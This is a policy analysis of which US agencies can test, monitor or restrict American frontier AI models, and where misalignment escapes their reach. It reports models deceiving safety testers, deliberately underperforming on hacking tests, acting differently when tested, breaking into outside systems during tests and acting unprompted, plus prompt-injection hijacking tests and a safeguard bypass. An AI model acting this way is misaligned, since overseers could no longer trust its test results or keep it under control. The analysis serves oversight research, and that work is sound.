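A model would fail the steerability test if it secretly pursued its own aims, and the controllability test if it hid its actions from its operators. An agency that adopts an American model therefore has a duty to look for some kinds of misalignment, even when no foreign actor is involved. This is probably the best counterexample to the claim that intelligence agencies have no legitimate reason to check whether an American model does what it is told.

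The memorandum also gave the NSA's director, acting for the Defense Department, and the DNI 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI for national security. The two officials also had to help write a joint strategy for managing AI risks. Both documents go to White House officials before any publication, and the testing methods may stay classified. Agencies must also prioritize research on steerability and controllability, and the memorandum includes plans for a test range for national security uses of AI if Congress funds it.

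Some of the memorandum's provisions on control concern companies. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no vendor can disable or materially change a model the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also move to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. These provisions came a few months after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms. They address the risk that a supplier, rather than a model, will refuse an order, though either refusal can leave a commander without a working system.

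An agency head can waive the rule on ending contracts for up to a year, and "test and evaluation arrangements" are among the permitted reasons. So the government could stop using a company's model for its operations and still test it for dangers.

The requirements protect only the agencies' own missions, so an agency that finds a model hard to steer can buy another one. The public text does not require it to warn other customers or write an assessment for policymakers. The agencies also test the version they intend to use, which may differ from the one the public gets. The requirements do not cover a developer's most advanced internal model until an agency wants to adopt it.

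NSPM-11 gives the agencies one way to test models they have not adopted. Its partnerships with willing companies, run through the AI Security Center, may include joint exercises in which testers act as attackers. The main purpose is to keep American models out of foreign hands. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) gives distillation as an example, in which one AI system queries another many times to imitate its performance. Such an exercise could also expose a misaligned model, but only by chance.

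### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced the AI task force and named it the "Super Intelligence Force", after his preferred term for the technology. Jay Clayton, the DNI, chairs it. The three other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), government personnel chief Scott Kupor, and Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

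The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), which cited the Wall Street Journal. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts the 120 days from that meeting, which would put the deadline at February 12, 2027.

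At the meeting, the members divided up the work. Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) lists three committees:

- Michael leads the committee on reporting and response, which is to develop ways for developers to warn the government early about "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.
- Kupor leads the committee on critical infrastructure.
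- Ferguson leads the committee on law enforcement and responsibility.

Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a separate working group on the White House accord. Trump and six AI companies signed this voluntary agreement in September, and it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump has called it "morally binding", but no court will enforce it.

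The task force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's science advisers. The study covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last of these is the closest the administration has come to requesting a study of loss of control of American models. David Sacks leads the study. According to Curi, he belongs to the camp within the administration that is wary of slowing developers down. His view may affect the recommendations more than the findings.

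The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents or a failure to take responsibility. But the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, and Clayton said any enforcement would go through the FTC or the Justice Department. Stan describes the group's first case as one in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, apparently with no foreign actor involved.

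### Whether Clayton's role gives the agencies a mission

On the public evidence, Trump gave Clayton a second job without giving the intelligence community a new mission. The task force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, and apart from Clayton, its named leaders come from outside the intelligence community. Science advisers, not the National Intelligence Council, are writing the risk study. Incident reports will go through a committee led by a Pentagon technology official. None of the tasks in the White House's account of the first meeting requires the CIA or the NSA to collect or analyze anything.

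Clayton's background also suggests that Trump wanted a coordinator rather than a spymaster. Before becoming DNI, Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. Kupor told Curi that audits and reports to company boards carry serious consequences under securities law, so Clayton's experience at the commission is directly relevant to the accord.

Before approving work on American companies, agency lawyers would look for a written direction that named an agency and a task. Someone might argue that even without one, putting the head of the intelligence community in charge of AI assigns the community this work by implication, because the President can give it additional functions. The lawyers would want more than an implication. If the charter contained a written direction, the agency it named could do the work, within the limits of the statutes.

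The distinction matters once companies start reporting incidents. Suppose a developer tells the task force that its model has deceived safety testers. As chair, Clayton can discuss the report with the other leaders. If the report then goes to the CIA, the usual rules on mission and on US persons apply. The developer's consent would help with the rules on US persons but would not satisfy the rules on mission. The task force would be wise to write down who may receive these reports, partly because companies will share less if they suspect the reports will end up in intelligence files.

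Clayton could still use one job to influence the other by proposing, as DNI, that the intelligence priorities include a question about losing control of advanced models. The agencies could answer part of it from foreign intelligence and public sources without a new mission. The next Annual Threat Assessment is due on February 1, less than two weeks before the task force's deadline, and Clayton is responsible for both. If the task force's report discusses the control of American models and the threat assessment does not, it will be hard to attribute the omission to a lack of interest from leadership.

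### What these roles leave out

The largest gap is misalignment without a cyber element. A model might falsify the results of safety research, manipulate its users or behave well only when it detects a test. None of these requires breaking into a computer, so they fall outside the NSA's benchmark.

The benchmark also measures only a model's capabilities, so it doesn't show misalignment, which concerns how the model tends to behave. Two models could get the same score for hacking even if one attacks only when a user tells it to and the other attacks whenever that helps it finish a task. A designation based on capability alone would treat them alike, although the second is far more dangerous to leave unattended.

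The NSA has one good reason to look for deception. If a model deliberately performs badly on a hacking test, its score is worthless, and the director may fail to designate it. Checking for this is part of running a valid test, so the agency could probably do it under the existing order. That authority would cover only deception that affects the measurement of cyber capability.

The timing of access leaves another gap, because the 30 days come before a planned release to trusted partners. A developer that keeps a model for its own use, for example to write code or do AI research, may never plan such a release. It could still ask for a determination while the model is under development, but the order gives it no reason to hurry. A misaligned internal model could cause harm before the government had any agreed opportunity to examine it.

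The 2024 memorandum's assignments on biological and chemical hazards are also no longer in force. The possibility of foreign misuse gives intelligence agencies a legal basis for assessing these hazards, but the June documents contain no public instruction to test models for them before release.

Finally, an agency might discover misalignment in a model and have no duty to tell the civilian testers. The public text of the June documents did not renew the 2024 rule on sharing test results. NSA staff may pass a finding to CAISI, and the order allows them to share their assessments with the developer "as appropriate", but the public text requires neither.

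## Civilian bodies that test American models by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can test an American model even if no foreigner is behind the danger, because its mandate isn't limited to foreign threats. It is therefore the obvious body to cover what intelligence agencies might miss. But developers choose whether to give it access to their models, nobody has to act on what it finds, and its instructions emphasize hacking and weapons rather than misalignment. In 2026 it also lost two directors and, reportedly, permission to publish its reviews.

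### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after its 2023 executive order on AI. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, as the institute's head of AI safety. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that he still held that post in mid-2026 and describes the center's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington.

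In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and gave it new instructions. The *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directs CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

CAISI is to assess the capabilities of both American and foreign systems, but to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" only in the systems of adversaries. An American model that secretly pursued its own aims would also be behaving covertly, but CAISI has no instruction to look for this. The words "such as" in the instructions leave room for other risks, so CAISI could probably test for misalignment without exceeding them.

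CAISI is also the industry's main contact in the government, and Lutnick told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. An office with those duties may find it awkward to publish bad news about an American product.

### Legal basis and resources

No statute establishes CAISI. In 2020 Congress told NIST to research how to measure AI systems and to support voluntary standards for them. CAISI works under NIST's general powers and the Commerce Secretary's instructions, so a Secretary can rename or redirect the center without asking Congress. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would establish the center by statute (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

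The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer puts the 2026 total at about $15 million by including half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. It also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

### What an agreement gives the government

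The AI Safety Institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. That brought the number of developers with agreements to five, and Meta is not one of them.

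Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*:

- CAISI can test a model before its release and again afterwards.
- Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what the model is able to do rather than what it agrees to do.
- Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and testing can take place in classified settings.
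- CAISI and the developers share information, which is meant to lead to "voluntary product improvements".

NIST did not announce the confidentiality terms. Whatever they are, a developer has some protection, because federal law makes it a crime for government employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without authority. But the law does not confine the results to CAISI, which convenes an interagency group of testers called the TRAINS Taskforce. Its founding members in 2024 included the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of the department's laboratories. A developer that gives the civilian testers access to a model may therefore be letting intelligence staff examine it too.

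The agreements also leave the developer free to release a model that did badly in testing, though developers sometimes fix the problems anyway. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that it had fixed them within one business day. OpenAI had a strong reason to fix these flaws because an outside attacker could have used them. A developer might be slower to act on a finding that meant retraining the model or delaying its release.

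Officials don't have to listen to CAISI either. Transformer gives the example of the export controls that the administration imposed on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, but a few presidential advisers and cabinet members made the decision, apparently with little regard to the results. In Transformer's view, the British institute has more influence on its own government, even though it has no regulatory powers. If so, CAISI's weakness is due to politics and money as well as law.

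CAISI has a separate arrangement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to help evaluate AI systems when agencies buy them. This procurement review applies only to products that a company wants to sell to the government.

### What CAISI has tested

By May 5, 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST did not break the total down by country, but most were presumably of American models, because NIST counted them as the kind of evaluation that the agreements with American developers make possible.

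Very few of those results are public. The table lists the main assessments that CAISI and its predecessor have published.

| Models | Country | Date | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet; o1 (both with the British institute) | United States | Late 2024 | Biology, hacking, software development |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | China | September 2025 | General capabilities, security, censorship |
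| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | Late 2025 | Hacking, software, science, mathematics |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Spring 2026 | General capabilities, hacking |
| GLM-5.2 | China | July 2026 | General capabilities, hacking, hijacking, safeguards |
| Kimi K3 (with the British institute) | China | July 2026 | Hacking |

NIST's list of the center's publications also has an entry on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. Every model assessment on the list since the renaming has been of a Chinese model.

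CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of how the center works. To measure hacking ability, the testers used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Chrome. They gave the model a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it, then asked it to build the most powerful attack it could. GLM-5.2 earned about 21% of the available points. The testers also planted instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to see whether an outsider could hijack the model. They asked it dangerous questions about hacking and biology to see what it would refuse, and it answered the biology questions more often than the American models did.

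CAISI uses American models for comparison, so the same report includes their results. On ExploitBench, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 38%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Chinese model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. The US government's published measurements of American models' hacking ability appear only in reports about Chinese models.

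In its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI estimated that the best American models tend to lead the best Chinese ones by about eight months. This estimate supports the fourth premise of the blind-spot argument, that new hazards appear first in American models.

CAISI needed the developers' help only for the American models in the comparison. It downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers, without using any Z.ai service. For the hacking tests, it used cloud services to access special versions of the American models with some safeguards switched off. It could also test a released American model as an ordinary customer, but the safeguards would hide some of what the model can do. It cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

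### The dispute over testing, April to June 2026

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director. The White House removed Burns after four days. Transformer links the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over.

The wider dispute was about Mythos, a model that had found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. National security officials concluded that intelligence agencies should evaluate such models before release.

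CAISI announced its three new agreements on May 5. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* reports that within days, CAISI staff received an order to take the web page down, and nobody told them why. The agreements probably survived, because CAISI kept testing frontier models, but the announcement was still missing from NIST's list in early December.

Around the same time, the Office of the National Cyber Director proposed an evaluation center inside the intelligence community. According to The Next Web, Commerce officials objected that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily and that other countries would see safety testing as a weapon of American security policy.

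The first objection looks overstated. Anthropic let the NSA test Mythos that spring. The British institute, which also tests Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, got an interim director in 2025 who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. But the institute is still a civilian body, and neither example shows how a company would react if it had to go through an intelligence agency. The second objection is harder to test and matters more if CAISI wants foreign partners.

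A third group in the administration wanted as little regulation as possible. David Sacks, the President's former AI adviser, said in May that "the real issue is not what the American labs do", and warned that Chinese and other models would soon have advanced hacking abilities. He was making a policy argument and did not mention legal limits.

The draft executive order that Trump declined to sign on May 21 would have given CAISI a formal mandate, according to The Next Web. The version he signed on June 2, Executive Order 14409, does not mention CAISI, as Axios pointed out in *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*.

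A week later, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies put the executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was one of those officials. CAISI could continue to test models and work with other agencies. Some officials complained that the executive order had assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

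The pause was evidently not complete. CAISI released its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and added GLM-5.3 later, so ABC News' statement in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. CAISI, the only federal tester with no foreign mandate, now publishes assessments only of foreign models. The order may have covered only American models, or officials may have made exceptions for Chinese ones.

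### CAISI from July to December 2026

Fall resigned on July 20, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting director of CAISI. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that Commerce officials described Fall's appointment as interim and expected to name a successor within weeks. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center's reports had stopped. In November, the center still had no permanent director.

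The center still had a part in testing in October, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described it as playing a role in the administration's voluntary framework. By then it had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Reuters, citing The Information, also reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. If so, Cairncross had a say in running the center while his office was proposing a rival to it. In November, two former officials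 told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics of the move fear the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think CAISI will gain prominence and perhaps money, according to ABC News. Both could happen. Decision-makers had largely ignored CAISI in June, so moving closer to them might help it, but a tester that answers to political officials is less credible when it clears a model. The move would not make CAISI an intelligence agency, because neither Cairncross's office nor Kratsios's belongs to the intelligence community.

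By early December, CAISI was seeking comments on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. It had also published advice on preparing for incidents that happen while a developer trains or tests a model.

### The Energy Department and the cybersecurity agency

The Energy Department tests models for nuclear risks because few others can. Its laboratories employ scientists with security clearances who can check whether a model's answer is right. A developer's own staff generally can't, because much of the information about how to design a nuclear weapon is secret by law.

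The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear stockpile, began testing Anthropic's Claude for nuclear risks in 2024. Anthropic took part voluntarily. In August 2025, the company announced that it and the agency had built a filter to tell dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones, and that the filter was about 96% accurate in early tests. Lutnick's instructions also list the Energy Department as a partner for CAISI's evaluations.

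The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. Its work on AI has mostly involved responding to attacks. SecurityWeek reported that in 2024 CISA ran an exercise in which more than 50 government and industry experts practiced sharing information about an incident involving an AI system. Its part in designing the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 brought it closer to testing.

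### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", while *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signers differ slightly from the companies that have agreements with CAISI. Microsoft has an agreement but did not sign the accord, and Meta and Nvidia signed without having announced an agreement.

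The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent outside auditor check them, and form a board committee to review the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). None of these steps gives a government body access to a model. The accord suggests that Congress or regulators might eventually write the steps into law. At the signing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

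Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people to watch over the companies. As of early November, the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies keep their promises. An audit could still be useful to the government if the company shared the results. It would also cover the company's internal practices, which CAISI's tests of finished models mostly do not.

### Whether anyone tests for misalignment

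None of the assessments CAISI has published since its renaming measures misalignment. The hijacking tests come closest, because they show a model doing something its user did not want, but in those tests an outside attacker has tricked the model. The safeguard tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests from people. Neither kind of test would reveal a model that deceives its developer or breaks out of a test environment on its own initiative.

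CAISI may have tested American models for misalignment without publishing the results. It has the expertise, since Christiano's field is alignment, and its 2024 assignment to test what models might do autonomously lapsed only in June 2026. But testing for misalignment requires different access from testing for hacking ability. Removing a model's safeguards helps testers measure how well it can hack, but the altered version may not behave like the one the developer releases or uses internally. Testers would also want records of what the model did during training, which the announced terms do not mention.

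CAISI's advice on incidents during training and testing may be its most relevant public work, because American models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. The advice covers how developers can prepare, but it does not involve a government tester checking whether a particular model is likely to break into outside systems.

The Energy Department's known tests concern what a model can tell people about nuclear weapons, and CISA has not published any tests of models for misalignment. The accord touches on misalignment because the companies agreed to protections against "unintended system access", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies and their auditors will be responsible for checking those protections.

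## Who can compel a developer to disclose, pause or withdraw a model

No federal agency has a general power to demand an American model, examine it and stop its release if it is dangerous, but several bodies can impose part of that process without the developer's consent. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, and the company took them offline for more than two weeks. The department's authority was doubtful, but no court ruled on it. The clearest duty to report that a model has deceived its own developer is in California law.

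An agency can be responsible for assessing a model without having the power to compel its developer. Members of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, whether the bureau had done its own analysis of the Anthropic models. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. But CAISI tests models only by agreement and can't restrict them. The NSA's benchmark for hacking ability likewise gives it no power to block a release.

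### Reports under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the President could direct industry toward military needs. The President can require companies to accept defense orders and fill them first. Section 705 also lets the President demand reports, records and testimony to carry out the act.

In *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act to demand information about AI. Under section 4.2, companies developing a "dual-use foundation model" had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data.

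The order defined these models by the danger they posed, regardless of who caused it. One of its three examples was a model capable of "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The duty also began during development, so a company could not avoid it by using a model only internally. This is the closest the federal government has come to a compulsory power aimed at misalignment.

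The executive order let the Commerce Department require information from developers, but not stop the release of a model that had done badly in a safety test. Critics doubted that the Defense Production Act could support routine reporting by software companies, and no court settled the question. In January 2024 the White House said it had used the act to compel reports from developers. The department proposed a rule for quarterly reports that September, but had not finished it when Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

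The revocation ended the duty but did not change the act, so a President could impose a similar duty by a new order. Congress renews most of the act for limited periods, and the relevant sections would have to be in force at the time.

In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use the act for the opposite purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might declare it essential to national security and force it to supply its model, Claude, without restrictions, even for uses the company considered unsafe. The government did not carry out the threat.

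### How export controls took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license for sending sensitive items abroad. The rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export". The department normally publishes its controls, but can also send a private "is-informed" letter that imposes a license requirement on a single company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers.

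Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners with fewer safeguards, to help them defend computer systems. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

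On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. The company now needed a license to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

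- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a license requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

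The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the exploit code.

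Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if its account is right, the bypass gave foreign intelligence services nothing they could not already get elsewhere. The government may have been more worried about what a better bypass would reveal, since Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model.

It is unclear what else the Commerce Department considered. Kessler declined to confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". He confirmed that there had been no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but they do not have to approve an is-informed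 letter.

Lutnick's letter restricted only foreigners' access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The restriction therefore worked as a complete withdrawal, partly by accident. The same letter might have much less effect on a developer that sold only to a few American companies and could verify who was using its model.

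The restriction on foreign employees also matters for unreleased models. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so a similar letter could disrupt work on an internal model even if it had no customers abroad. The government would still need to justify the letter by the risk of foreign access, and evidence that the model deceived its developers would not establish that risk.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. On June 18, Rep. Liccardo's office published *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick questioning this new use of export controls. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

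On June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the controls stayed in place for everyone else. Lutnick also reserved the right to adjust the license requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

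Four days later Lutnick ended the license requirement for both models in a third letter, which Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported bypass more than 99% of the time but also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. The company said CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

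Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, faster warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for government tests. It published these commitments on June 30, as the controls ended. But according to Axios, Lutnick had already mentioned Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and releases in his June 26 letter, so the two sides had probably discussed at least some of the commitments while the controls were still in force.

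There are doubts about the Commerce Department's authority over models. Customers normally use a model over the internet, while its weights stay on the developer's or a cloud company's computers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown points out that Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have it. The department had also never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

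Legion's lawsuit could have tested these points, but it ended after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Such an order is hard to challenge because the 2018 act exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies.

The threat of another letter may now matter more than the law. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the committee that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" against companies that do not join the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409. A developer that depends on foreign customers or staff therefore has a strong reason to take part.

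### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The Defense Department can exclude a supplier from its purchases if it finds a "supply chain risk". Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) reports that the department notified Anthropic of such a finding in letters dated March 3, 2026. The department had wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic had refused to drop its contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

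The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Section 3252 of title 10 covers purchases for sensitive military systems. Section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security, covers federal purchases more broadly. Challenges under section 4713 go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington.

On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), found the section 3252 designation unlawful. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum. The government had argued that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery, but undisputed evidence showed that the company lacked the access to do so. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The court held that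 the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair process.

The appeals court reached the opposite result under section 4713, upholding the designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Anthropic had argued that the law targets saboteurs and other hostile actors. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority replied that the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On that reading, a supplier that openly enforces limits on how the military may use its product can be a supply chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warned that the ruling makes ordinary contract terms risky for suppliers.

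The rulings conflict in their reasoning, but each concerns a different statute. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued that the full court is likely to take the case because it has reversed similar pro-executive rulings three times since 2018.

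Even if the designation survives, it does not let the Pentagon inspect a model or take it off the market. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the government told the district court the section 3252 designation did not stop defense contractors from using Claude in unrelated work. The broad reading of section 4713 would not easily cover misalignment, because the statute concerns the risk that a "person" will manipulate a product, and a model that misbehaves on its own is not a person.

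### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can demand information from a developer in two main ways. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer detailed questions about their business, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. If it does suspect an unfair or deceptive practice, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. It can ask a court to enforce either kind of demand.

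The Federal Trade Commission has used civil investigative demands and section 6(b) orders to get information from frontier developers. In 2023 it sent OpenAI a demand about possible harm to consumers from ChatGPT. In January 2024 it used section 6(b) to question Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about investments and partnerships in AI. In September 2025 it questioned companies including OpenAI, Meta and xAI about the effects of companion chatbots on children.

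None of these inquiries was mainly about loss of control, but the commission could plausibly investigate it. A developer that publicly claims its model has passed safety tests, while hiding results that show otherwise, may be deceiving its customers. The commission would have a weaker case against a developer that makes no public claims about an internal model.

The FTC can also make a company give up a model, though so far it has done so only in cases that didn't involve frontier models. A 2021 settlement required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models it had built with users' photos without proper consent. To get a similar remedy against a frontier developer, the commission would need proof of a legal violation or the company's agreement, which would take far longer than issuing an export-control letter.

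### Criminal investigation

Criminal investigators have the strongest means of getting evidence. Even when a case has no foreign link, a grand jury can subpoena a developer's records and employees, and a judge can approve a search if there is probable cause to believe it will produce evidence of a crime.

Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to illegally access or damage a computer. It cites the federal laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, and specifically covers people who use AI agents to access data illegally. The order creates no new crime and gives investigators no new powers.

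These laws work best against a human hacker who directs a model. The main offenses in the computer-crime law require someone to act intentionally or knowingly. If a model breaks into another company's system without instructions, its developer may not have intended the break-in, and the model cannot be a defendant. Prosecutors would have a better case if the developer knew the model was likely to do it again and kept running it, but courts have not settled how the law applies then. No frontier developer appears to have been publicly prosecuted over its model's own actions.

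A criminal investigation could reveal a great deal about a dangerous model. But investigators would be looking for evidence of a crime, not judging whether the model is safe, and grand jury secrecy limits what they can share with other agencies.

### Congressional subpoenas

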